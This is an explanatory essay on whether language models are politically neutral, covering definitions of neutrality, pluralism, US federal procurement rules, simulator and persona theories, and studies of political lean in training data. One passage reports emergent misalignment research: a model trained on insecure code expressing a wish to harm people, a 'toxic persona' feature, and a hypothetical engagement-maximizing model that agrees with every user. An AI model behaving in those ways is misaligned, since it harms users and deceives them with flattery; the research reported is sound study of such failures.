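# Do Language Models Hold Many Viewpoints or One? Evidence, and Tests of Neutrality

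## What it means to call a language model neutral

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models learn from enormous collections of writing by people who disagree about politics, religion and morals. Researchers who study viewpoint neutrality ask what happens to that disagreement in the trained model. The model might be able to put each side's case equally well, form a standpoint separate from both sides and describe the dispute without joining either, or adopt whichever view dominates the text it learned from. Developers advertise neutrality, and the US government now requires it of the models it buys, but the word refers to several different properties.

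### From training text to assistant

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is the opening of an editorial against gun control, or of a speech at a rally for stricter gun laws, the model will likely write more of the same editorial or speech.

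Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Developers give it example answers to imitate, then have people or other models compare alternative replies, and adjust it toward the preferred ones. Views can enter during pretraining, through the mix of writers in the corpus, or during post-training, through the preferences of whoever writes the examples and rates the replies. A lean is a consistent tilt toward one side across many questions.

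### Four claims under one word

Suppose a user asks a language model whether the United States should have stricter gun laws. Each answer belongs to a viewpoint, which is a position and the reasons its holders give for it. Someone who calls the model neutral on this question could be making any of four claims.

Calling a language model neutral may mean that it has access to each viewpoint. When asked, such a model can write a case against stricter gun laws that gun owners would accept as their own, and a case for stricter laws that gun-control campaigners would accept as theirs. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a policy statement from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, includes this aim under the name "Ideological Turing Test": the model should describe each side's views in ways "that side would recognize and support".

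Balance concerns how the model treats the sides relative to each other, and it needs a stated standard, such as equal length or equally good evidence. A model has a meta-perspective if it presents the gun debate as a debate, attributing the argument from self-defense to gun-rights supporters and the argument from mass shootings to their opponents, and by default adopting neither. The remaining claim is that the model endorses no side. Endorsing stricter gun laws means asserting that they are right, defending that assertion when a user objects, and reasoning from it elsewhere, for instance by taking it for granted when writing a public-safety plan for a city council.

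A model can meet any of these conditions while failing another. It might write three full paragraphs for stricter gun laws and a few bullet points against them, a contrast Anthropic uses to illustrate a low score for even-handedness. If it writes a full essay for the neglected side when asked again more firmly, it had access to that side but lacked balance. Two caricatures of equal length would be balanced by at least one standard, but neither gun owners nor campaigners would recognize themselves in them.

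A model can also write both essays equally well and then, when the user asks for its own opinion, favor stricter laws and keep that position through several rounds of objections. This model has access and balance but still endorses a side. A model that evades the question by replying only that Congress passed a major gun law in 1968 endorses nothing, but it also lacks a meta-perspective because it has not represented any viewpoint. And a model may attribute every argument to the people who hold it, adopt none of them, and still give one side eight sentences and the other side one.

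These mismatches limit what a test result can prove. If a model ticks "agree" on a questionnaire item about gun laws, it has at most asserted a position. The answer doesn't show whether the model would defend that position when challenged, or whether it could have argued the opposite case just as well.

### Standards a claim of neutrality can appeal to

The simplest standard is the midpoint of a scale. If a survey runs from 1 (much looser gun laws) to 5 (much stricter), a neutral model answers 3. Another standard is to match public opinion, and the two can differ widely. In a hypothetical country where 55 percent of people answer 5 and 45 percent answer 1, the average is 3.2. A model that always answers 3 is close to that average, but no citizen agrees with it. A model that matched this public would answer 5 in 55 percent of conversations and 1 in the rest, so every user would get a one-sided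 reply. Matching public opinion also requires choosing a public, and those of Texas and Japan would give very different targets on guns.

Neutrality can also mean equal treatment of matched requests, which requires no scale. A tester asks a model for a persuasive essay for stricter gun laws, then one against them, and compares the help it gives. This method can test essays, speeches and jokes, which a questionnaire cannot. Matching the requests is difficult because the opposite of "argue for a handgun ban" could be "argue for abolishing all gun laws" or "argue for keeping the laws we have". A model could give equal help with the first pairing but not the second.

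One definition of neutrality requires a single answer to cover all reasonable views. An answer on gun laws might have to include bans, licensing, background checks, the present rules and repeal, and someone has to decide which views count as reasonable. Another definition requires approval by both sides, so the people who hold the views judge the answer. In one version, maximum equal approval, the best answer is one that both sides like about equally and that could not please either side more without pleasing the other less.

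Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposal for building AI systems that serve people with different values, gave formal definitions to several of these ideas under the name of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer to a question in its response. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time.)
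- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

An Overton-pluralistic model *M* responds to a question *x* with the full set of reasonable answers, *W(x)*, so *M(x) = W(x)*. A steerable model also takes an attribute *a*, such as "gun-rights supporter", and its response *M(x, a)* must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. A distributional model gives each answer *y* with a probability equal to that answer's frequency in the population. Overton pluralism thus corresponds to coverage, steerable pluralism is close to access, and distributional pluralism corresponds to a match with public opinion.

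Much depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A claim with little evidence can therefore qualify if enough people believe it. They acknowledge that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance, and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has, though models at the time did this poorly. Steering a model with a broad label like "gun owner" risks producing a stereotype. The distributional kind reproduces common opinions more often than rare ones, even when the common opinion is harmful, and it is unclear whose opinions should set the frequencies for a general-purpose chatbot. OvertonScore, a later measure based on the Overton kind, relies on people's own judgments of whether an answer represents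 them.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take neutrality to mean impartiality, or not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue, mostly from political philosophy, that no AI system can be fully neutral.

Being neutral already means affirming certain values, such as tolerance and civility, which some political doctrines reject. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, held by moderates, so a chatbot that recommends a compromise on gun laws sides with people who favor compromise. Saying nothing does not help, because inaction favors whichever side is already stronger. In a country with permissive gun laws, for example, silence favors people who want to keep them. Finally, nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and an observer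 cannot fully know what a decision-maker intended.

Fisher and colleagues also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. The training text contains its authors' biases, and the people who rate answers during post-training add their own, sometimes on purpose. A model's answers are also partly random, so it could favor stricter gun laws in half its replies and oppose them in the other half. It would then be partisan in every conversation, even though it was neutral on average.

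Some of these steps are stronger than others. The point about tolerance rules out neutrality toward every possible doctrine, but it has little force in an ordinary gun-control dispute if both sides accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede, in discussing alternative views, that neutrality in justifying a political principle may be possible for people who accept its underlying values. The point about verification concerns what observers can know, and a system could be neutral even if no one could show it. The technical obstacles apply to current methods, and better methods might reduce them. The argument about the midpoint seems to me the most damaging in practice, because it undermines a standard that many tests rely on without stating it.

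Fisher and colleagues give reasons both for and against wanting a model to be neutral. A neutral model respects the user's freedom to decide, and it suits questions on which reasonable people differ. But many users prefer a model that shares their opinions, and a reply that presents every view can overwhelm the reader. The hardest objection concerns accuracy, since equal treatment may force a model to repeat poor information when one viewpoint has worse information behind it than another.

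They respond to the impossibility argument by aiming for approximations, following the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Four of the eight techniques they describe concern a single answer. The model can refuse the gun-control question, avoid it by giving a related fact, set out all the reasonable views (their version of Overton pluralism), or take a side and label the answer as biased. Each has a drawback. Refusal withholds information, and a model that refuses only one side's requests is biased across its answers even if each refusal looks harmless. Avoidance can mislead, since a bare statement of current law may sound like approval of it.

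Three more techniques concern a system's behavior as a whole. Under uniform neutrality, the model gives every user the same answer. Under reflective neutrality, it mirrors each user's bias, so a gun owner in Wyoming and a gun-control campaigner in Boston get opposite replies. System transparency means publishing the model's biases, for which Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" with separate entries for different kinds of question, such as economic and social ones. The last technique applies to the whole market, where users can choose among many models with different, known biases. Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other, so a developer who promises to approximate neutrality has not said how the model will behave.

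Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 used. They put each of 150 political questions into 20 formats, for 3,000 prompts. GPT-4o set out several reasonable views in 99.3 percent of its answers, while R1 took a side without labeling it in about 21 percent and Llama in about 8 percent. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude offered a range of views 68.8 percent of the time. Calling that a fault requires first deciding that those rights are beyond reasonable dispute, and the coverage standard always requires a decision of this kind. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on 15 answers per dataset found 75 percent agreement. Newer models have long since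 replaced all four.

### Who claims neutrality and who demands it

The strongest demand for neutrality comes from the US government as a customer. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

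The exception is wide enough to cover a model that writes a fierce essay against gun control on request. On the order's wording, even a model with a slant might qualify if users could easily find out about the slant. Vendors can meet the demand for openness by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), the model's specifications or its test results. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, this is closer to transparency than to neutrality. The order adopts none of the five standards above, and the only ideological dogma it names is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas means in practice.

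The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and requires agencies to write both of the order's principles into new contracts. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report offending outputs. An agency that wants more assurance may also request the results of the vendor's bias tests, for example from paired prompts on political topics, but the memo doesn't require these tests and sets no passing score. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

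Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, calls for a mandatory bias-testing plan and treats violations as possible grounds for ending a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, loosened its requirements. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to GSA's draft contract clause, including the "unbiased AI principles". According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the final version mostly drops that term, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts"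 toward accurate and objective answers to factual questions. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the GSA clause has an effective date of October 19, 2026, and that formal rulemaking is still to follow. The Pentagon issued its own guidance one day after that date. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that this guidance describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplies template contract language. The original principles therefore remain in force, though with softer wording in GSA contracts. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

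Developers had written policies before the order. Anthropic has trained its models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024. Under one of these, Claude should discuss different perspectives on topics such as gun control and express no personal opinion. Other parts of the policy call for neutral terminology and for several perspectives where there is no moral or empirical consensus. Together, these parts cover all four claims, though Anthropic admits that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The company published the policy and its own test results under pressure. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, notes that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused it of pushing liberal ideology.

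OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two relevant rules from the early 2025 version. "Assume an objective point of view" concerns the default answer and comes close to a meta-perspective, while "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" requires the model to provide access to different viewpoints. In January 2025, OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper. A spokesperson attributed the change to streamlining and pointed to the Model Spec, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025).

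Both companies' rules describe defaults. Users can override OpenAI's two rules, and Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A gun-rights group and a gun-control group could each run a partisan chatbot on the same OpenAI or Anthropic model without breaking that company's neutrality rules.

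## How predicting text gives a model many voices

A gun-rights group and a gun-control group can build chatbots on the same model because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text by writers on both sides. In an invented example, 70 percent of a corpus's documents on gun laws come from type A authors, who oppose stricter laws, and 30 percent come from type B authors, who favor them. Each document has ten sentences, and every sentence expresses its author's view.

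A model that did not track the author's side would give B's side a probability of 0.3 at every sentence. For a ten-sentence document by a B author, the combined probability would be 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. A model that inferred the author's side from the first sentence would give B's side a probability of 0.3 there and close to 1 afterward, so its probability for the whole document would stay close to 0.3. Pretraining adjusts a model to make the actual text more probable, so it strongly favors tracking the author. Nobody labels the documents, so the model has to rely on clues such as vocabulary, tone or the name of a website.

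### A weighted sum of authors

The prediction of an ideal model of this kind is a mixture:

*p(text | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × pₖ(text | context)*

Here *k* is a type of author, *P(k | context)* is the probability that this type wrote the context so far, and *pₖ(text | context)* is the probability that this type would continue with this text. The model averages what every type would write, giving more weight to the more likely types. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same structure to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The hidden variable there is a "concept", such as the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography, but the arithmetic is the same for an author's politics. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "infer latent" and "condition on the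 latent", where a latent is something the model never observes directly.

Suppose a prompt contains the phrase "common-sense gun safety", which B authors write with probability 0.02 and A authors with probability 0.002. Bayes' rule multiplies each author type's starting weight by its probability of writing the phrase. That gives 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for B and 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0014 for A. Dividing each by their total, 0.0074, puts B's weight at about 0.81 and A's at about 0.19. A second, independent phrase with the same ratio would raise B's weight to about 0.98.

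Without the phrase, the output depends on how the software picks from the model's probabilities. Sampling produces A's view 70 percent of the time, while always taking the likelier answer produces it every time. Many systems get a result between these two by using a setting called temperature to sharpen the probabilities before sampling. If the view depends on a single word, a temperature of 0.5 raises 70 percent to about 84 percent.

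The model can express B's view, since adding a phrase or two to the prompt brings it out. It is not balanced if balance means expressing both views equally often. Depending on a setting unrelated to what the model learned, A's view is either the more common one or the only one that appears. A tester who reads only the likeliest answers would therefore conclude that the model has one opinion, but would find two by varying the prompts.

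Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks toward zero as examples are added to the prompt, so the starting proportions eventually stop mattering. In the gun example, each telling phrase multiplies the odds by ten, so an author type with a starting weight of 1 in 1,000 would need three phrases to reach even odds and four to reach 91 percent. Prompting can therefore still bring out a rare view, though it takes more than for a common one.

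The proof assumes, however, that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that the right concept is among those behind the training text, and that this concept differs enough from the others. A viewpoint that nobody wrote down fails the second condition. One that appears in only a few documents may fail the first, because the model has little text from which to learn how its holders argue.

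### Evidence from small networks

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no information about who wrote each article.

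Of the articles the trained network produced, 31 percent fitted the first group of authors, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the authors who believed everything. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word). When Andreas fixed the starting state to the average for articles by the first group, the network wrote that group's propositions 89 percent of the time. The network had learned to keep each article consistent with a single author, even though it contradicted itself from one article to the next.

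Product reviews are a more natural case, since reviewers often disagree with one another but each is usually consistent. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. During training, one neuron came to predict with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favorable. Setting that neuron to a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

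Liking a pair of pants is much simpler than having a position on gun laws, and both networks are far smaller than current models. Andreas also shows the process failing in a larger model. A GPT-3 model generated a passage in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then added that their mother always made it for them as a child. An author with coherent beliefs would not write that. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still only approximate the ideal that the formula describes.

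### Simulators, roles and perspectives

The best-known account built on this picture is *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus calls a model trained purely on prediction a simulator, and the characters in its text simulacra. The simulator relates to the simulacra as the laws of physics relate to the things they govern. A letter-writer in a generated text may be furious about background checks without the rule that produces the next word being furious about anything. Janus compares using GPT as an agent with goals to using "an agnostic politician to endorse hardline beliefs", since the politician could easily argue the other party's case.

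The comparison to a politician fits the formula only partly, because the mixture doesn't guarantee that the model will write both speeches equally well. Its training data may contain far more of one side's writing, or better examples of it.

Janus also argues that it is too simple to picture the prompt as selecting one author from a set. Most prompts never occurred in the training text, and a model that has learned how meanings combine can write as someone nobody ever recorded, such as a pacifist who collects antique rifles. The prompt also grows with every generated word, so the implied author keeps changing. The *k* in the formula is therefore better read as a shifting combination of traits than as an entry on a list.

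*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. It describes a chatbot's role-play as closer to improvised theater than to a scripted play, because the model's character is never fixed in advance. The model keeps a "superposition" of characters, meaning a distribution over all those that fit the conversation so far.

Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot does not choose an object at the start and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. An opinion on gun laws could arise in the same way. A user who asks for the model's view might get support for licensing,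 then regenerate the reply and get opposition to it, with both answers consistent with the earlier conversation.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". On their role-play account, a partisan rant that a user tricks a chatbot into writing shows that the training text contained people who rant and that the model can continue in their style, but doesn't prove that the model holds those opinions. Regenerating a reply many times is more informative, since they expect invented answers to vary widely and answers fixed by the model's training to stay much the same. They restrict the account to base models, though, and say it is unclear whether it holds after post-training.

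In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) extend the idea from characters to perspectives. A perspective can belong to a person, a culture, a log file that no person wrote, or code with thousands of contributors. They argue that every prompt, even one that seems unrelated to values, induces some perspective.

To test this, they gave an early-2023 version of GPT-3.5 two questionnaires from psychology, one on ten personal values, such as tradition and benevolence, and one on six cultural values, such as individualism. They changed only the surroundings of the questions, in three ways:

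- The questions followed a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke.
- The questions appeared as a chat, as a configuration file, or as code in Python, C++ or LaTeX.
- The questions followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a type of music, such as jazz, gospel or heavy metal.

Each condition was repeated with 50 random orderings of the answer options. The conversations and the formats significantly shifted all sixteen values, and the music paragraphs shifted all but three. For instance, presenting the questions as C++ code rather than as a chat lowered the scores for benevolence.

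Kovač and colleagues compared these shifts with changes in people, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The largest shift in the model was 5.86. The largest they found in human studies was 0.53, which appeared both in people followed from age 20 to 28 and in students who had read a text meant to make them more benevolent.

The gap of more than ten to one is misleading because the two figures use different kinds of spread. The spread for people reflects how much individuals differ from one another, while the spread for the model reflects only how much its scores change when the answer options are shuffled. A small spread makes *d* large even when the change in the average is modest. The finding that irrelevant context changes the model's answers does not depend on this comparison, and it is enough to cast doubt on any test that asks its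 questions in a single format.

To measure deliberate steering, the same researchers told 16 models to answer as a person with particular values. They then scored how far those values rose above the rest, with 0 meaning no effect. On the personal-values questionnaire, Meta's base model LLaMA-65B scored only 0.09, while a version the company Upstage trained to follow instructions scored 0.52. The best GPT-3.5 result was 0.68.

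This complicates the idea that base models have many voices and post-training suppresses them. A base model may contain a perspective and still respond poorly to a direct request for it, because it continues documents rather than following instructions. A low score under one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the perspective is missing.

### One character among many

Most people never use a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at Anthropic, applies this account to finished assistants. It argues that post-training selects and refines one of the characters, or "personas", that a model has learned to simulate. Users mostly interact with this character, called "the Assistant".

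In the formula's terms, post-training changes the weights. A version of *The Persona Selection Model* on the forum LessWrong describes this more formally. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. If it shows the Assistant giving reply *y* to request *x*, hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further, and the theory does not require the Assistant to be the same character in every context.

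The main support comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. A model trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would give the trained answers. Someone who secretly plants flaws in code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to adopt a malicious persona.

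Studies of models' internal workings support the same conclusion. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) compared a model's activations before and after such training and found several "misaligned persona" features. One of them, a "toxic persona", controlled the bad behavior most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, which suggests that the training drew on a character the model already had.

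The theory implies that a model could acquire a political lean from the style of its training examples alone, though its proponents do not draw this conclusion. If a developer's example answers use a tone or vocabulary more common among supporters of gun control, training on them could give more weight to personas who support gun control, even if no example mentions guns. This inference would need a direct test.

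Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant persona explains. On what they call the operating-system view, the model is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the router view, which lies between the two, a simple mechanism chooses which persona appears.

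A router could affect political balance. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to maximize user engagement that learns to search for whichever persona a user finds engaging. On gun laws, such a model might agree with both the hunter and the campaigner, although none of its personas aimed to please everyone.

One of their experiments suggests that post-training affects what a model writes for other speakers as well as the Assistant's own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says a coin flip will decide the Assistant's task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It favored the more agreeable task across many variants, whereas the base model put the chances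 near 50 percent. If the Assistant's political preferences carry over to other speakers in the same way, they could slant the essays the model writes on behalf of either side.

### Whether many voices make a view above them

A language model can learn to argue both sides of the gun debate without learning to describe the debate neutrally. Predicting both sides' text does require some representation of who believes what, which is part of a meta-perspective. But a meta-perspective also requires a voice that reports the views without adopting any, and training on a mixture of authors doesn't guarantee one. If the corpus contains only authors who argue for A or for B, the model will argue for A or for B. It averages the two groups' probabilities, so it might have a 70% chance of writing an essay for A and a 30% chance of writing one for B, but it won't write a single essay explaining that people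 disagree.

A model can write the explanatory essay if the corpus includes people who write that way (type C), such as encyclopedia editors. A prompt that looks like the first line of a reference article raises C's weight, and the model then describes the dispute without taking a side. But C is only one type of author, and a prompt that looks like an angry letter will raise the weight of A or B instead. Writing in the encyclopedia style also requires choices, such as whether to write "assault weapons" or "modern sporting rifles" and which arguments to mention. Fisher and colleagues' objection that the middle is itself a position applies here too.

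The toy encyclopedia shows that covering both sides does not by itself make an author neutral. Its third group of authors accepted every proposition from both camps, so they asserted contradictions as fact. Andreas adds that the network as a whole did not belong to any of the three groups, and that there is no reason to expect such a model to have an overall belief about any proposition.

Janus rejects as an unnecessary hypothesis the idea that GPT is an agent that cares only about playing roles. The writer Gwern had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough start to see it this way. An agent that wanted to predict text well would try to make the text easier to predict, but GPT's training gives it no reason to do so, because during pretraining its output doesn't affect the text it has to predict later.

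The best reply for the other side relies on what the model must learn rather than on the player. A novel may include both a gun owner and a campaigner, and its author understands them both and decides how their argument goes. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a story requires modeling its implicit author as well as its characters. Predicting a debate transcript similarly requires tracking both speakers at once, including what each thinks of the other. So to predict its training text, a model must learn a view that takes in several viewpoints together.

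Janus argues that a predictor learns the structure behind all the texts rather than copies of the people who wrote them. That would explain how it can write for the pacifist rifle collector. Shanahan and colleagues similarly say that the simulator "contains multitudes" and can do at least as much as all its characters combined. Something does seem to stay the same across roles, at least on factual matters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its statements much more than its internal representation of truth.

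This reply makes a good case that the model contains something like a map of the disagreement that belongs to neither side. It does not show that the model's answers are neutral by default. Shanahan and colleagues say in the same passage that the simulator is in another sense weaker than its characters, because it has no beliefs or preferences of its own. The model could use the same map to write as a partisan speechwriter or as an encyclopedia editor, and the context still determines which.

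One could test this disagreement by giving a base model an unmarked question about gun laws and sampling many continuations. If the model only reproduces the mixture of viewpoints in its training text, the share of continuations that describe both sides without taking one should roughly match the share in similar documents. If the model's share were much higher, prediction alone would have produced a standpoint that the training text does not account for.

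## Which way the training text and base models lean

If a base model averages over the people who wrote its training text, its default answers should lean toward whichever side wrote more of it. Most companies keep their training text secret, but a few developers publish theirs. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the text behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap, so a lean common to all three cannot come from one shared dataset.

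### Counting left and right

The researchers drew random samples of 200,000 documents from most of the corpora and 500,000 from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 3. They excluded code and mathematics collections and text that was not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labeled each document left, right or neutral based on its vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies it favored and what it left out. The neutral label included nonpolitical text, such as recipes, as well as centrist editorials. If only one model detected a lean, the researchers used that model's label. If the models disagreed about the direction, the researchers used Gemma's label.

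| Corpus | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

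Political text makes up a small part of every corpus, on average 5.4 percent in pretraining and about 2.5 percent in post-training. Of the pretraining documents that take a side, 62 to 72 percent lean left. That is close to the 70–30 split in the invented gun-law corpus, though the majority there opposed stricter laws. The political text in the post-training sets leans left much more heavily.

The classifiers missed left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, they identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles and 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. The gap was smaller on documents from Dolma, at 89 and 81 percent. Because the classifiers often labeled left-leaning text as neutral, the real ratios could be higher than those in the table.

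Neutral documents mislabeled as left or right may matter more. The classifiers gave a left or right label to 14 percent of the news articles that people had rated neutral. The rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because the classifiers flagged only 6 percent of Dolma 3. But neutral documents in Dolma 3 outnumber flagged ones by more than fifteen to one, so an error rate of just 2 percent would account for almost a third of everything flagged. The test on Dolma documents included no neutral ones, so it can't show how often the classifiers mislabeled them.

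Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from popular US news sites. Left-leaning sites supplied 80 to 86 percent of the matches in the three corpora that record web addresses. This is weaker evidence of a left lean than it seems, because 74 of the 94 sites on the list (79 percent) count as left-leaning, so equal numbers of documents from every site would have given nearly the same result. The count also covered only documents that the classifiers had already labeled left or right.

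### Comparing the text with the models' answers

Ceron and colleagues tested whether the models share the lean of their training text by scoring both on eight policy issues, including the welfare state, immigration and environmental protection. To score the text, they used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The text's score is *(S − O) / (S + O)*, where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. The Pile has 1,061 documents for stronger environmental protection and 313 against, so it scores 0.54 on that issue.

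For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. Each statement appeared in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of its meaning. They combined every version with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers each time, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy is an average over the relevant statements:

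*stance = average of (aⱼ × rⱼ)*

Here *rⱼ* is the model's response to statement *j*, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, and *aⱼ* is 1 if agreeing supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state. A model that agrees with both a statement and its reversal scores near 0.

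The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match) across seven pairings of a model with a dataset. Five pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, so the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. The Pythia result is therefore compatible with no relationship, and many of Pythia's answers were invalid.

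The coding of the issues also pushes the correlation up. Support is the left-leaning position on four issues, such as the welfare state, and opposition is the left-leaning position on the other four, such as limits on immigration. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will have mostly positive scores on the first four issues and mostly negative scores on the rest, so their scores will correlate. On the published counts, a hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue, whatever its training text contained, would have a correlation of 0.90 with The Pile, slightly above the average for the real models.

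The 0.88 figure is therefore good evidence that the text and the models lean the same way on most issues, but poor evidence that a model leans further on the issues where its own training text does. The corpora are also too similar to separate their effects. Scores for the four pretraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average, and those for RefinedWeb (Falcon 2's training text) and The Pile (Pythia's) correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2's answers would fit The Pile about as well as RefinedWeb.

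Ceron and colleagues infer that models acquire their stances mostly in pretraining, because the correlation between the model's stances and those in its training text is 0.91 or 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and rises only to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. But a model whose stances were a tenth as strong as those in its training text could still correlate with it perfectly. The base models' stances were weak, so they may lean in the same direction as the later models, but much less strongly.

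### Experiments that changed the text

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the models. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on corpora that differ only in their political mix and compare their answers. Training large models from scratch is expensive, so researchers have instead continued pretraining finished models on slanted text.

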